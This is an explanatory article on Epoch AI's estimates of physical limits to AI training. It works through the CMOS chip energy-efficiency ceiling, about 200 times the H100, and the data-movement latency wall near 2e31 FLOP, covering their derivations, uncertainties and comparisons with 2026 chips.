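# Epoch AI's estimates of physical limits on AI scaling: chip energy efficiency and the latency wall

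## What the two estimates limit and why they were made

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that measures how fast artificial intelligence is growing, has published two estimates of how far physics and hardware allow AI training to grow. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that processors built with today's transistor technology can become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that year. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that, because data must move within and between chips, a three-month training run starts to waste much of its hardware above about 2e28 FLOP and cannot exceed about 2e31 FLOP, however many chips it uses. The lower threshold is called the utilization cliff and the upper one the latency wall. A FLOP is one floating-point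 operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and 2e28 means 2 × 10^28.

The growth of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, motivated both papers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain-language account of the 2024 paper, puts that growth at 4 to 5 times a year for frontier models between 2010 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year for language models since 2020. Ten years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by almost ten million. The growth has to stop eventually, and the question is whether a physical limit will stop it, and which one.

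Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in training compute so far. In Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch AI's director estimated that the computing power a dollar buys had risen about 35% a year, or 0.12 orders of magnitude, while training compute had risen 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Most of the rest came from spending more money on more chips. Researchers trained the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, on 8 GPUs (the processors used for most AI training) in 12 hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months.

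Developers could also make each training run longer, but only to a limited extent. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods go out of date in the meantime. Sevilla points out that if one developer spent ten years on a run, a rival who started in the tenth year, with newer chips and better algorithms, would end up with the better model. A much bigger run therefore needs chips that do more computation per joule, or more chips working at once. Ho and colleagues estimated how much more energy-efficient chips can get, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how many chips can usefully work on one model.

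Epoch AI became an independent nonprofit in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff that year. Epoch AI (2026) lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the clients who pay for some of its work. Anson Ho is a researcher there. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder, and Ege Erdil, who worked on both papers, left the staff in 2025 to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Besiroglu remains an adviser to Epoch AI. David Schneider-Joseph, an outside collaborator, did part of the work on a research fellowship.

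### How energy limits computing

Nearly all digital chips today use complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) circuits, which represent a bit as a voltage. Charge on a transistor and its attached wire represents a 1, and no charge represents a 0. To change a 1 to a 0, the circuit drains the charge to ground, and the stored energy becomes heat. To change it back, the circuit draws new charge from the power supply. Every operation uses energy because it requires these switches, and a single multiplication requires many of them.

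Engineers measure a chip's energy efficiency in operations per joule, or FLOP/J. The H100 performs about 1e15 16-bit (FP16) operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4e12 FLOP/J. Operations on shorter numbers use less energy. Ho and colleagues made their estimate for the 4-bit format FP4, then converted it to FP16 to compare it with the H100.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued from thermodynamics that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure puts a memory that could have been in either of two states into a single state. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. The same reasoning applies to any operation whose inputs cannot be recovered from its output, such as an AND gate, which outputs 0 for three different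 pairs of inputs.

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the Landauer minimum is 2.9e-21 joules per bit. Ho and colleagues give 4e-21 because they leave out the factor ln 2, but this error is too small to matter in an estimate meant to be right to within a factor of ten. One 16-bit operation on an H100 uses about 7e-13 joules, about 250 million times the minimum for a single bit. Most of that gap can't be closed, because random thermal motion would constantly flip a bit held at the Landauer minimum, each operation involves many bits, and the wires need charging too. The estimated ceiling on energy efficiency is therefore only 200 times that of the H100.

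Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes progress towards the ceiling. *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"* (Koomey, 2015) reports that computations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years in the half-century before 2000 and every 2.7 years after it. The old pace gives a hundredfold gain per decade, and the new one about thirteenfold. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors also needed proportionally less power. AI chips have improved somewhat faster than computers in general, with efficiency doubling every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

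Even that rate is slow compared with the growth in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4, the largest training run uses about 3.6 times as much energy each year. Once efficiency stops improving, energy use has to grow as fast as compute.

### How thousands of chips train one model

A language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mostly of large matrices of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a token by its matrices and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces a prediction. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the prediction's error. Training averages the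 gradient over a batch of tokens and adjusts all the parameters slightly. Each such update is called a gradient step.

The arithmetic is easy to count. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, which adds 4. Therefore

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

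How many tokens should a model of a given size get? The usual answer is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022: for the best result from a fixed amount of compute, train on about 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters the compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². (All this is for dense models, which use every parameter on every token.)

Under the rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2e24 FLOP. With batches of 4 million tokens, it needs 500,000 gradient steps, so each step can take at most about 16 seconds if training is to finish in three months. A model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much compute, which a hundred times as many chips could in principle supply. But at the same batch size it also needs ten times as many steps, so each must finish in about 1.6 seconds.

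Larger batches would cut the number of steps, up to a point. While batches are small the gradient is a noisy estimate, and doubling the batch lets one step do nearly the work of two. Beyond the critical batch size the estimate is already good and extra tokens add little to it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which the improvement from one step is

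ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit / b),

where b is the batch size, b_crit the critical batch size and ΔL_max the improvement that an infinitely large batch would give. At the critical size a step achieves half of the maximum. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so ten times the arithmetic buys less than twice the progress. How fast the critical batch size rises as models grow turns out to matter more to the latency wall than almost anything else.

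Developers can divide the work among chips in four ways, and the training of Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, used three of them. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Falcon-180B had 64 copies, each handling about 65,000 of the 4.2 million tokens in a batch, and the copies had to combine their gradients once per step. Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into successive stages on different chips, and each stage passes its results to the next. Each copy of Falcon-180B had 8 stages.

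Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices. Within each stage, 8 GPUs each held part of each matrix and did part of each multiplication. They had to combine their results after every one or two multiplications, so developers have used this method only over the fastest links available, such as Nvidia's NVLink. The whole cluster had 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

Expert parallelism, which Falcon-180B did not use, applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them, so different chips can hold different experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this completes the list of parallelism methods, because a single matrix multiplication can only be split along the batch or the matrix, and separate multiplications can only be assigned to different chips by layer or by expert.

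Combining the methods reduces traffic between chips, because the data each method moves grows with its own degree of splitting, while the number of chips is the product of all the degrees. Three moderate degrees of splitting therefore make a large cluster with less traffic than one very high degree.

Two kinds of step in training must run in sequence, however many chips are used. A layer cannot start on a token until the layer below it has finished, and a gradient step cannot start until the previous one has updated the parameters. Pipeline parallelism spreads the layers over many chips, but each token still goes through them in order. If Falcon-180B's batch had gone through its 8 pipeline stages in one piece, each stage would have been idle seven-eighths of the time. Developers avoid most of this waste by splitting the batch into small portions, so that the stages work on different tokens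 at once. With 32 portions in the simplest schedule, the idle share falls to 18%, but each token still takes just as long to get through the model.

The shortest possible training time is therefore the number of steps, times the number of layers a token must cross forwards and backwards in each step, times the minimum time per layer. Once each layer takes its minimum time, adding chips doesn't reduce any of these numbers.

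### Limits on efficiency and limits on what is possible

That minimum delay is latency, the time an operation or message takes no matter how little data it involves. Bandwidth, the amount of data a link or memory can move per second, sets a very different limit.

When bandwidth is short, chips wait for data, and utilization, the share of their arithmetic capacity that the training run uses, falls. Adding chips still helps. In a typical case described by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, utilization falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of GPUs, so eight times as many GPUs would run at half the utilization and do four times as much work. The 2e28 threshold is a limit of this kind, which a developer with enough money can exceed by accepting the waste.

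When latency is the constraint, utilization is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, so eight times as many GPUs do no more work in the same time. The 2e31 figure is a limit of this second kind, and it is absolute for a run of fixed length.

The energy ceiling is closer to the bandwidth case. It limits how much computing one joule can do, but anyone who can pay for more joules can still do more computing. Electricity is a minor expense now. Ho and colleagues put the power for an H100 over five years at about $3,000, against a purchase price of $30,000. They were concerned with what happens as chips get cheaper and energy does not. The price of electricity would then set a minimum cost for each operation, however cheap the hardware became.

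Both estimates apply only to the kinds of technology their papers specify. Ho and colleagues cover digital chips that represent bits by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the switching energy as heat. They leave out reversible or "adiabatic" circuits, which recover part of that energy, as well as optical links, analog computing and carbon nanotubes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume networks made of stacked layers, training by successive gradient steps, GPUs and connections much like those of 2024, and developers who follow the Chinchilla rule. A developer could get past the latency wall by training a huge model on fewer tokens than the rule calls for, but the model would be worse than the same compute could have produced.

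## The energy limit derived from chip physics

Ho and colleagues reached their ceiling by adding up the energy that one 4-bit operation would cost on the best processor they think CMOS technology allows. They counted two expenses, switching the transistors that do the arithmetic and charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

Q_S is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N_T is the number of switches per operation. In the second term, C_L is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt), L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the supply voltage. Charging a wire loses ½CV² as heat and discharging it loses the same amount, so the formula has no factor of one half. The limit in FLOP/J is one divided by the total energy per operation.

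Nobody knows how far engineers can push any of these six quantities, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range. Each midpoint below is the geometric mean of the range's two ends, or the square root of their product.

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J | 1.7e-19 J |
| Switches per operation, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance of wire, C_L | 2e-11 to 2e-10 F/m | 6.3e-11 F/m |
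| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

### Where the ranges come from

The range for Q_S starts from the Landauer minimum. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times that much energy, and earlier papers had put the lowest practical switching energy between 3e-20 and 6e-19 joules. Ho and colleagues widened this range slightly. Gates on present chips use at least 1e-16 joules, so even the pessimistic end of the range would be a hundredfold improvement. *Energy efficiency as a metric*, a slide deck from the era of 0.25-micrometre chips, contains a similar forecast that switching energy would fall from 100,000 kT to 100 kT, or about 4e-19 joules at room temperature.

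They based N_T on a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, counting 368 transistors and rounding down to 300. The figure of six transistors per AND gate comes from an answer on Electrical Engineering Stack Exchange. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a given clock cycle, so the lower end of the range is 30. The upper end of 3,000 assumes that control circuitry raises the transistor count tenfold and that none are idle. The H100 suggests that a tenfold overhead is realistic. It has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

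Wire capacitance has hardly changed, and industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 all list values near 2e-10 farads per metre. Better insulation between the wires could reduce it about fourfold at most, and thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. The estimate's range nevertheless allows for a tenfold reduction.

To estimate wire length, Ho and colleagues divided the H100's power among its transistors and got about 240 nm of wire per transistor. That is five times the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, in chips of that generation. They assumed this ratio would hold as transistors shrink. The industry roadmap projects that the pitch will fall only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037, which gives the upper end of 190 nm. The lower end assumes a pitch of 2.5 nm, based on a gate 0.5 nm wide, the size of a single cell of the silicon crystal. *Predicting GPU Performance*,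 an earlier Epoch AI forecast, assumes slightly less shrinking, stopping at or before key dimensions of 0.7 nm.

The formula omits three other losses. One is the energy used to store a bit, which is too small to matter. Another is short-circuit loss, which occurs when current briefly runs straight from the supply to ground while a gate switches. Including it would change the answer by a factor of 1.5 at most.

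Leakage is the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. At the 10 nanoamperes per transistor reported for some older designs, the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts, most of the chip's power budget. For FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s, the same calculation gives about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues concluded that leakage would stay negligible as long as the supply voltage stays high enough.

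### From the ranges to a factor of 207

At the midpoints, switching uses 1.7e-19 × 300, or about 5e-17 joules per operation. Charging the wires takes 6.3e-11 × 4.9e-8 × 300 × 0.06, or about 5.5e-17 joules. The total is about 1.1e-16 joules, which corresponds to 9e15 FLOP/J.

The published estimate is half that, 4.7e15. Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation rather than just combining midpoints. They drew random values for every quantity from its range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and computed the ceiling each time. In most draws, one of the two energy terms is well above the other and makes up most of the total. For example, if switching energy is ten times its midpoint and wiring energy is a tenth of its midpoint, the deviations cancel on a logarithmic scale, but the total energy is about five times as high. The average ceiling is therefore lower than the one computed from midpoints.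 The simulation also let the quantities vary together, in either direction, because nobody knows how they depend on one another, and this widened the spread of the wiring energy.

The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. This is why Ho and colleagues summarize the remaining room for improvement as a range, "50 to 1000x."

The paper's printed range for wires alone, 1.5e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP/J, is wrong at both ends. The paper's own inputs give 2.4e13 to 1.3e19 FLOP/J, and the printed figures are what the formula yields if the voltage is not squared. The simulation does not seem to contain this error, because its result is 4.7e15 FLOP/J. With the voltage unsquared, the midpoint calculation would give only about 3.6e15 FLOP/J, and the simulation would have given less than that.

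The last step is to compare this limit with the H100. The H100 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic, so Ho and colleagues converted the 4-bit limit to FP16. They assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because the work in long multiplication grows with the square of the numbers' length. Dividing 4.7e15 by 16 gives 2.9e14 FLOP/J at FP16, or 207 times the H100's 1.4e12.

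### How close current chips are

On many chips, halving the length of the numbers lets the chip do twice as much work on the same power, rather than the four times expected if energy grew with the square of the length. AMD's MI355X performs 2.5, 5 and 10 petaFLOP per second (1 petaFLOP is 1e15 FLOP) at 16, 8 and 4 bits, according to Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350*. The two newest chips, Nvidia's Rubin GPU and AMD's MI455X, gain about fourfold from 16 to 8 bits but only twofold from 8 to 4. Nvidia lists 4, 17.5 and 35 petaFLOP per second for Rubin, and AMD lists 5, 20.1 and 40.3 for the MI455X, released in July 2026. This is likely because only the multiplier shrinks with the square of the length, while the number of bits to store and move shrinks in proportion to the length.

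The size of the gap depends heavily on the conversion rule. If each halving of precision doubles efficiency, the 4-bit ceiling converts to 1.2e15 FLOP/J at FP16, and the H100 is about 800 times below it instead of 207.

Comparing the chips at 4 bits avoids the conversion. The table shows each chip's peak speed divided by its rated power. The ratings for Rubin (2.3 kW) and the MI455X (1.7 kW) are unofficial figures from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Those for Maia 200, a chip for running trained models, come from Microsoft's *Maia 200*.

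| Chip | FP4 per joule | Room below FP4 ceiling | FP16 per joule | Room below FP16 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | – | – | 1.4e12 | 207× |
| MI355X | 7.1e12 | 660× | 1.8e12 | 160× |
| Maia 200 | 1.3e13 | 350× | – | – |
| Rubin | 1.5e13 | 310× | 1.7e12 | 170× |
| MI455X | 2.4e13 | 200× | 2.9e12 | 100× |

The best chip of 2026 is still about 200 times less energy-efficient than the limit for 4-bit operations. The gap is wider for whole systems, because a rack also has to power processors, switches and other parts. According to Nvidia, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has a maximum design power of 227 kW, which works out to 1.1e13 FP4 operations per joule.

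Efficiency at 16 bits only doubled from the H100 to the MI455X, over roughly four years. That is nearer 20% a year than the 40% that Epoch AI measured in 2024. Much of the improvement since the H100 came from using shorter numbers, and the ceiling already assumes 4-bit numbers. Better manufacturing also helps only gradually. Lee (2026) reported in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's latest experimental process, which the company labels as below 1 nanometre, is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometre chip of 2021. Gaining a factor of 200 would take ten such steps.

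### Memory and voltage

The weakest part of the derivation is its treatment of memory. Ho and colleagues based their wire lengths on the wires inside the arithmetic unit and assumed these represented all the wires on the chip. Some memory power enters indirectly, because they worked out the 240 nm from the H100's total power. But the formula has no separate term for fetching data from memory chips, which they list as taking about 5e-12 joules per bit today. That is more than 20,000 times the energy of a whole 4-bit operation at the ceiling.

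Rubin, for example, can read 19.2 terabytes per second from memory, so at full speed it does about 230 4-bit operations for every bit it reads. At 5e-12 joules per bit, reading alone uses 2.2e-14 joules per operation. A chip with perfect arithmetic and the same memory traffic would be limited to about 4.6e13 FLOP/J, a hundredth of the estimated ceiling and only three times what Rubin achieves today. That limit could be raised, because large matrix multiplications can reuse each number far more often and engineers can bring memory closer to the logic. But to reach 4.7e15 FLOP/J, they would also have to cut the memory energy per operation about a hundredfold.

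The supply voltage is the other uncertain input, and it has a large effect because energy use depends on its square. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues rejected the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts as unworkable in complex circuits, but used 0.1 volts as the low end of their range. The studies they cite differ on the practical minimum. One group found that several circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts. Another argued for at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to limit leakage and another 0.3 to deliver enough current.

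Commercial chips may not reach the low voltage this estimate assumes. Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, calculated that energy efficiency would be best below 0.5 volts, but almost thirty years later commercial AI chips still run above that level. Lower voltage makes transistors slower, so the owner needs more chips for the same work. It also makes leakage harder to ignore, as the estimate does, because a slower circuit leaks for longer during each operation. This is why the energy optimum in those studies is at 0.2 volts and not lower. If the voltage stopped falling at 0.5 volts, the midpoint calculation would give 3.5e15 FLOP/J instead of 9e15.

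Both problems suggest that the real ceiling is lower than 4.7e15. This is consistent with calling the number an upper bound, as Ho and colleagues do in places. But they also treat it as a forecast, with a 50% chance that progress ends before a 207-fold improvement, and as a forecast it is probably too high.

Earlier estimates were even higher because most of them counted only the energy used by the transistors and left out the wires. The transistor term alone gives a midpoint of 1.9e16 FLOP/J. Adding the wires halves that limit, and the simulation lowers it further. Earlier work also rarely included error bars. Ho and colleagues mention a 2005 paper by the computer scientist Michael Frank, which put the maximum for that year's technology at about 1e10 FLOP/J for 64-bit numbers. They note that without a stated uncertainty, nobody can tell whether later chips have proved the estimate wrong.

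### Reversible computing and other ways past the ceiling

Frank is also a leading advocate of reversible computing, which most directly challenges the idea that a CMOS ceiling is a physical limit. A reversible circuit's outputs determine its inputs, so the Landauer minimum does not apply. The circuit also moves charge in and out gradually, so most of the energy returns to the power supply. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R over a time T much longer than RC loses about CV² × RC/T. Taking ten times as long therefore cuts the loss tenfold but makes the circuit slower.

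Frank built test systems with reversible logic at MIT in the 1990s. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes a more recent one, Ice River, from the London startup Vaire Computing, which has its energy-recycling power supply on the chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives modest energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 MHz. The adder's factor is consistent with the power saving of around 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*.

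Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, that the team deliberately kept the first chip's logic simple and would aim for competitive performance with the second. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of up to 4,000 times the efficiency of ordinary chips, and Vaire's plan for a commercially competitive product by 2027 or 2028. Vaire says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years".

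A factor of 1.4 on an adder is far below 4,000. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay on the future of chips, argues that reversible designs are more complicated and make error correction harder, and that their benefit is much weaker on Earth than in space, where energy is expensive and heat is difficult to shed. Ho and colleagues worried more specifically that designers would have to rework their circuits substantially so that signals arrive in sync. They set reversible computing aside without judging whether it can work.

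Other technologies outside their definition have their own drawbacks. Analog and in-memory computing would avoid much of the traffic between memory and logic, and optical links would replace some of the wires whose charging accounts for most of the energy use. Superconducting circuits can get much closer to the thermodynamic minimum. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses about five times that minimum to switch. However, it works at -269°C, where even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat.

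### Use in forecasts

Forecasters have used the estimate more than they have examined it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, relies on it twice, first to cap how much computing a dollar can buy. The model's developers multiplied 5e15 FLOP/J by the energy a dollar buys at 1 cent per kWh, spread the result over ten years, and got 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar, which is 100,000 times their starting value. But 5e15 is the 4-bit ceiling, while the starting value is the H100's 16-bit performance. With the 16-bit ceiling, which they mention in the same passage, the cap would be about 1e22. This error is well within their range of two orders of magnitude either way.

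The efficiency ceiling can also be used to estimate a limit on the world's total computing. If chips at that ceiling used 1% of the energy the Earth radiates, they could perform about 2e38 FLOP per year.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on how far AI could improve its own hardware and software, takes the 200-fold figure as the limit of the current paradigm. It estimates that a different technology could reach 3e19 FLOP/J at the Landauer minimum, assuming about ten bit erasures per 8-bit operation. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 1e13 FLOP/J the note gives for today's chips. Reversible computing could exceed this limit.

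Neither work tests the six ranges, and published criticism of the estimate is hard to find. Ho and colleagues got comments from specialists, including Frank, before publication and presented the paper at an IEEE conference on new approaches to computing. They called it a first pass that others should improve, but nobody seems to have published a revised version.

### Cheap computing and very large training runs

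At 10 cents per kWh, the industrial price that Ho and colleagues used, a dollar buys 3.6e7 joules, enough for a chip at the FP16 ceiling to perform about 1e22 operations. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run for five years delivers roughly 5e18 operations per dollar. The price of computing could therefore fall by a factor of about 2,000 before the cost of electricity alone prevented it from falling further.

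Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, still gives energy efficiency gains of roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips could reach the ceiling, a 207-fold improvement over the H100, in about 16 years. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, as Ho and colleagues report for GPUs over the 15 years before their paper, it would take about 21 years.

Ho and colleagues also asked how large a training run the world's energy could support. Humanity used about 5e20 joules of primary energy in 2021. Chips at the FP16 efficiency ceiling could perform about 1e35 FLOP with that energy, roughly ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The electricity would cost around $14 trillion at 10 cents per kWh. They offered this as an extreme case in which energy is the only constraint, and concluded that CMOS chips can become efficient enough for much larger runs than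 today's. Even with a ceiling a hundred times lower, the same energy would support 1e33 FLOP, still well above the latency wall.

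## The latency wall derived from a model of training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived the latency wall by multiplying the shortest time a gradient step can take by the number of steps a model needs. The wall depends on delays rather than energy, so more energy-efficient chips would not change it.

Epoch AI treats a language model as a stack of L blocks, each with two weight matrices applied one after the other. In the forward pass, a token therefore goes through 2L matrix multiplications in sequence. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic, but only half of it has to happen in sequence. For each matrix, one multiplication computes the gradient needed to continue the backward pass. Another computes the gradient of the weights, which isn't needed until the end of the training step, so other chips can compute it in the meantime. The backward pass thus adds 2L multiplications to the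 sequence, for a total of 4L.

If each multiplication takes at least t_L seconds, including the time to pass on the result, a step takes at least 4 × L × t_L. Under the Chinchilla rule a model with N parameters needs 20N tokens, or 20N/B steps with batches of B tokens. All the steps have to fit into the training time t:

(20N / B) × 4 × L × t_L ≤ t

N ≤ t × B / (80 × L × t_L)

The number of chips appears nowhere in the formula. In the baseline case, t is three months (7.9 million seconds), B is 4 million tokens, L is 100 and t_L is 9 microseconds:

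N ≤ (7.9e6 × 4e6) / (80 × 100 × 9e-6) ≈ 4.4e14

The largest model that can finish training in three months has about 440 trillion parameters. It trains on 8.8e15 tokens in 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each, whereas a model with 100 billion parameters would have about 16 seconds per step. The training compute is 120N², or 2.3e31 FLOP. The arithmetic alone would take about three billion H100s running at their rated speed for the full three months.

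The paper's abstract gives the wall as "about 10^31", while the text gives 2e31, because the abstract rounds to the nearest power of ten. It also rounds the utilization cliff from 2e28 to 1e28. Epoch AI's plain-language account uses 120 layers instead of 100, which gives 1.6e31, or 2e31 when rounded.

### Where the 9 microseconds come from

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured half of the delay by timing matrix multiplications of many sizes on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, using Nvidia's standard software library. Smaller matrices took less time, but only down to about 4.5 microseconds. Shrinking them further did not save time, because the remaining time goes into starting and finishing the program on the chip and fetching data from memory.

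The other 4.5 microseconds are an allowance for the network. Chips that have shared a multiplication combine their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce. A single message over InfiniBand, the usual network between machines, takes about 1 microsecond. But a typical all-reduce among the eight GPUs of one machine took about 10 microseconds, according to a 2018 Nvidia presentation that the paper cites, so the allowance was optimistic for the software of the time. With 10 microseconds instead of 4.5, the total delay would be 14.5 microseconds and the wall would drop to about 9e30 FLOP.

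Software has since reduced communication latency, at least for small groups of chips. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) cut the time of a small all-reduce on four of Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs from 11.0 to 2.37 microseconds. Most earlier programs made all the chips wait for one another at fixed points, which added more than a microsecond each time. In the new programs, each chip detects the data's arrival from the data itself. Adding 2.37 microseconds to the A100's 4.5 would put the latency wall at about 4e31.

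All of that applies to chips joined by NVLink, but a run near the wall would have to split each matrix over many more chips than a single NVLink group has held so far. In common network layouts, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of machines. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a mesh layout, with direct connections between machines, in which the delay doesn't grow.

None of these delays matters now. Falcon-180B's GPUs spent roughly a millisecond on each large matrix multiplication, so 9 microseconds would have been less than 1% of that time.

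### How far to trust the number

Compute grows with the square of N, so the wall depends on the square of everything in the formula:

wall = 120 × (t × B / (80 × L × t_L))²

Doubling the batch size or the training time quadruples the latency wall, and doubling the depth or the delay cuts it to a quarter. If each of these four inputs were off by a factor of two, and all the errors pushed the wall in the same direction, the wall would be off by a factor of 256. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their estimates only "within one or two orders of magnitude."

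Training time is the input that developers control most directly. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than roughly nine months are uneconomical. A nine-month run would raise the latency wall to 2e32 FLOP, nine times the baseline. Epoch AI's separate forecast for 2030, which assumes a nine-month run, larger batches and longer delays, gives a range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

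### Why utilization falls before the wall

To get each batch through the model as quickly as possible, a training run at the latency wall would have to leave most of its chips idle while the batch was in other layers. Keeping the chips busy makes each batch take longer, so latency alone begins to cut utilization at about 3e30 FLOP, one ninth of the wall.

The factor of nine comes from the schedule. Suppose each of the 100 layers is a separate pipeline stage. Under a schedule that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024, no chip is idle if the developer splits the batch into about twice as many portions as there are stages, here 200. A chip performs six multiplications for each portion, two forward and four backward. The weight gradients now add to the time, because the same chip computes them and has no idle time in which to do so. At 9 microseconds each, the 1,200 multiplications take 10.8 milliseconds,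 three times the minimum for a step. Only a third as many steps then fit into three months, which allows a third of the tokens and a third of the parameters, and so a ninth of the compute.

Bandwidth becomes a problem much earlier, because each chip has less work to do per step in larger runs. At a fixed batch size, a model ten times larger needs a cluster a hundred times larger but only ten times as much arithmetic per step, so each chip does a tenth as much. Larger batches only partly offset this.

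Smaller matrix multiplications need more data per operation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations and moves 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data to a quarter, so each operation needs twice as much data. An H100 can do about 300 8-bit multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. For square matrices, reading and arithmetic take equally long at about 900 rows. With smaller matrices, reading takes longer, so the arithmetic units are idle some of the time.

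The links between machines are slower than memory and impose a stricter limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a machine with eight H100s needs a piece of each weight matrix with about 26,000 rows and columns to keep its network from falling behind. Their formulas can be combined into a rule for the largest efficient run when bandwidth is the constraint and the weights sit in main memory:

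utilization cliff ∝ (network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴

By this rule, faster arithmetic lowers the cliff unless bandwidth keeps up. From the A100 machine to the H100 machine, arithmetic became 3.2 times faster, but network bandwidth only doubled and memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.2. The cliff therefore fell by about a quarter, from 2.6e28 to 1.9e28 FLOP.

The H100's arithmetic units start to sit idle for lack of data at a smaller scale than the A100's. But the H100 is faster in every respect, so a cluster of H100s can still do at least as much work as an equally large cluster of A100s.

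### The simulator and its results

The formulas treat one constraint at a time, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulator that combines the constraints. The user supplies an amount of training compute, and the program derives the model's shape and batch size from scaling rules. It then looks for the smallest cluster that can finish the run in three months, trying every way of dividing the work among the chips.

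For each arrangement, the simulator estimates how long a gradient step takes. It takes the longer of the time for arithmetic and the time for moving data through the GPU's levels of memory and over the network, then adds the delays that cannot overlap with other work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, give each H100 a network bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second within a machine and 100 between machines. The simulator assumes chip speeds that the researchers measured under sustained load, which are lower than the advertised speeds because chips slow down when they get hot.

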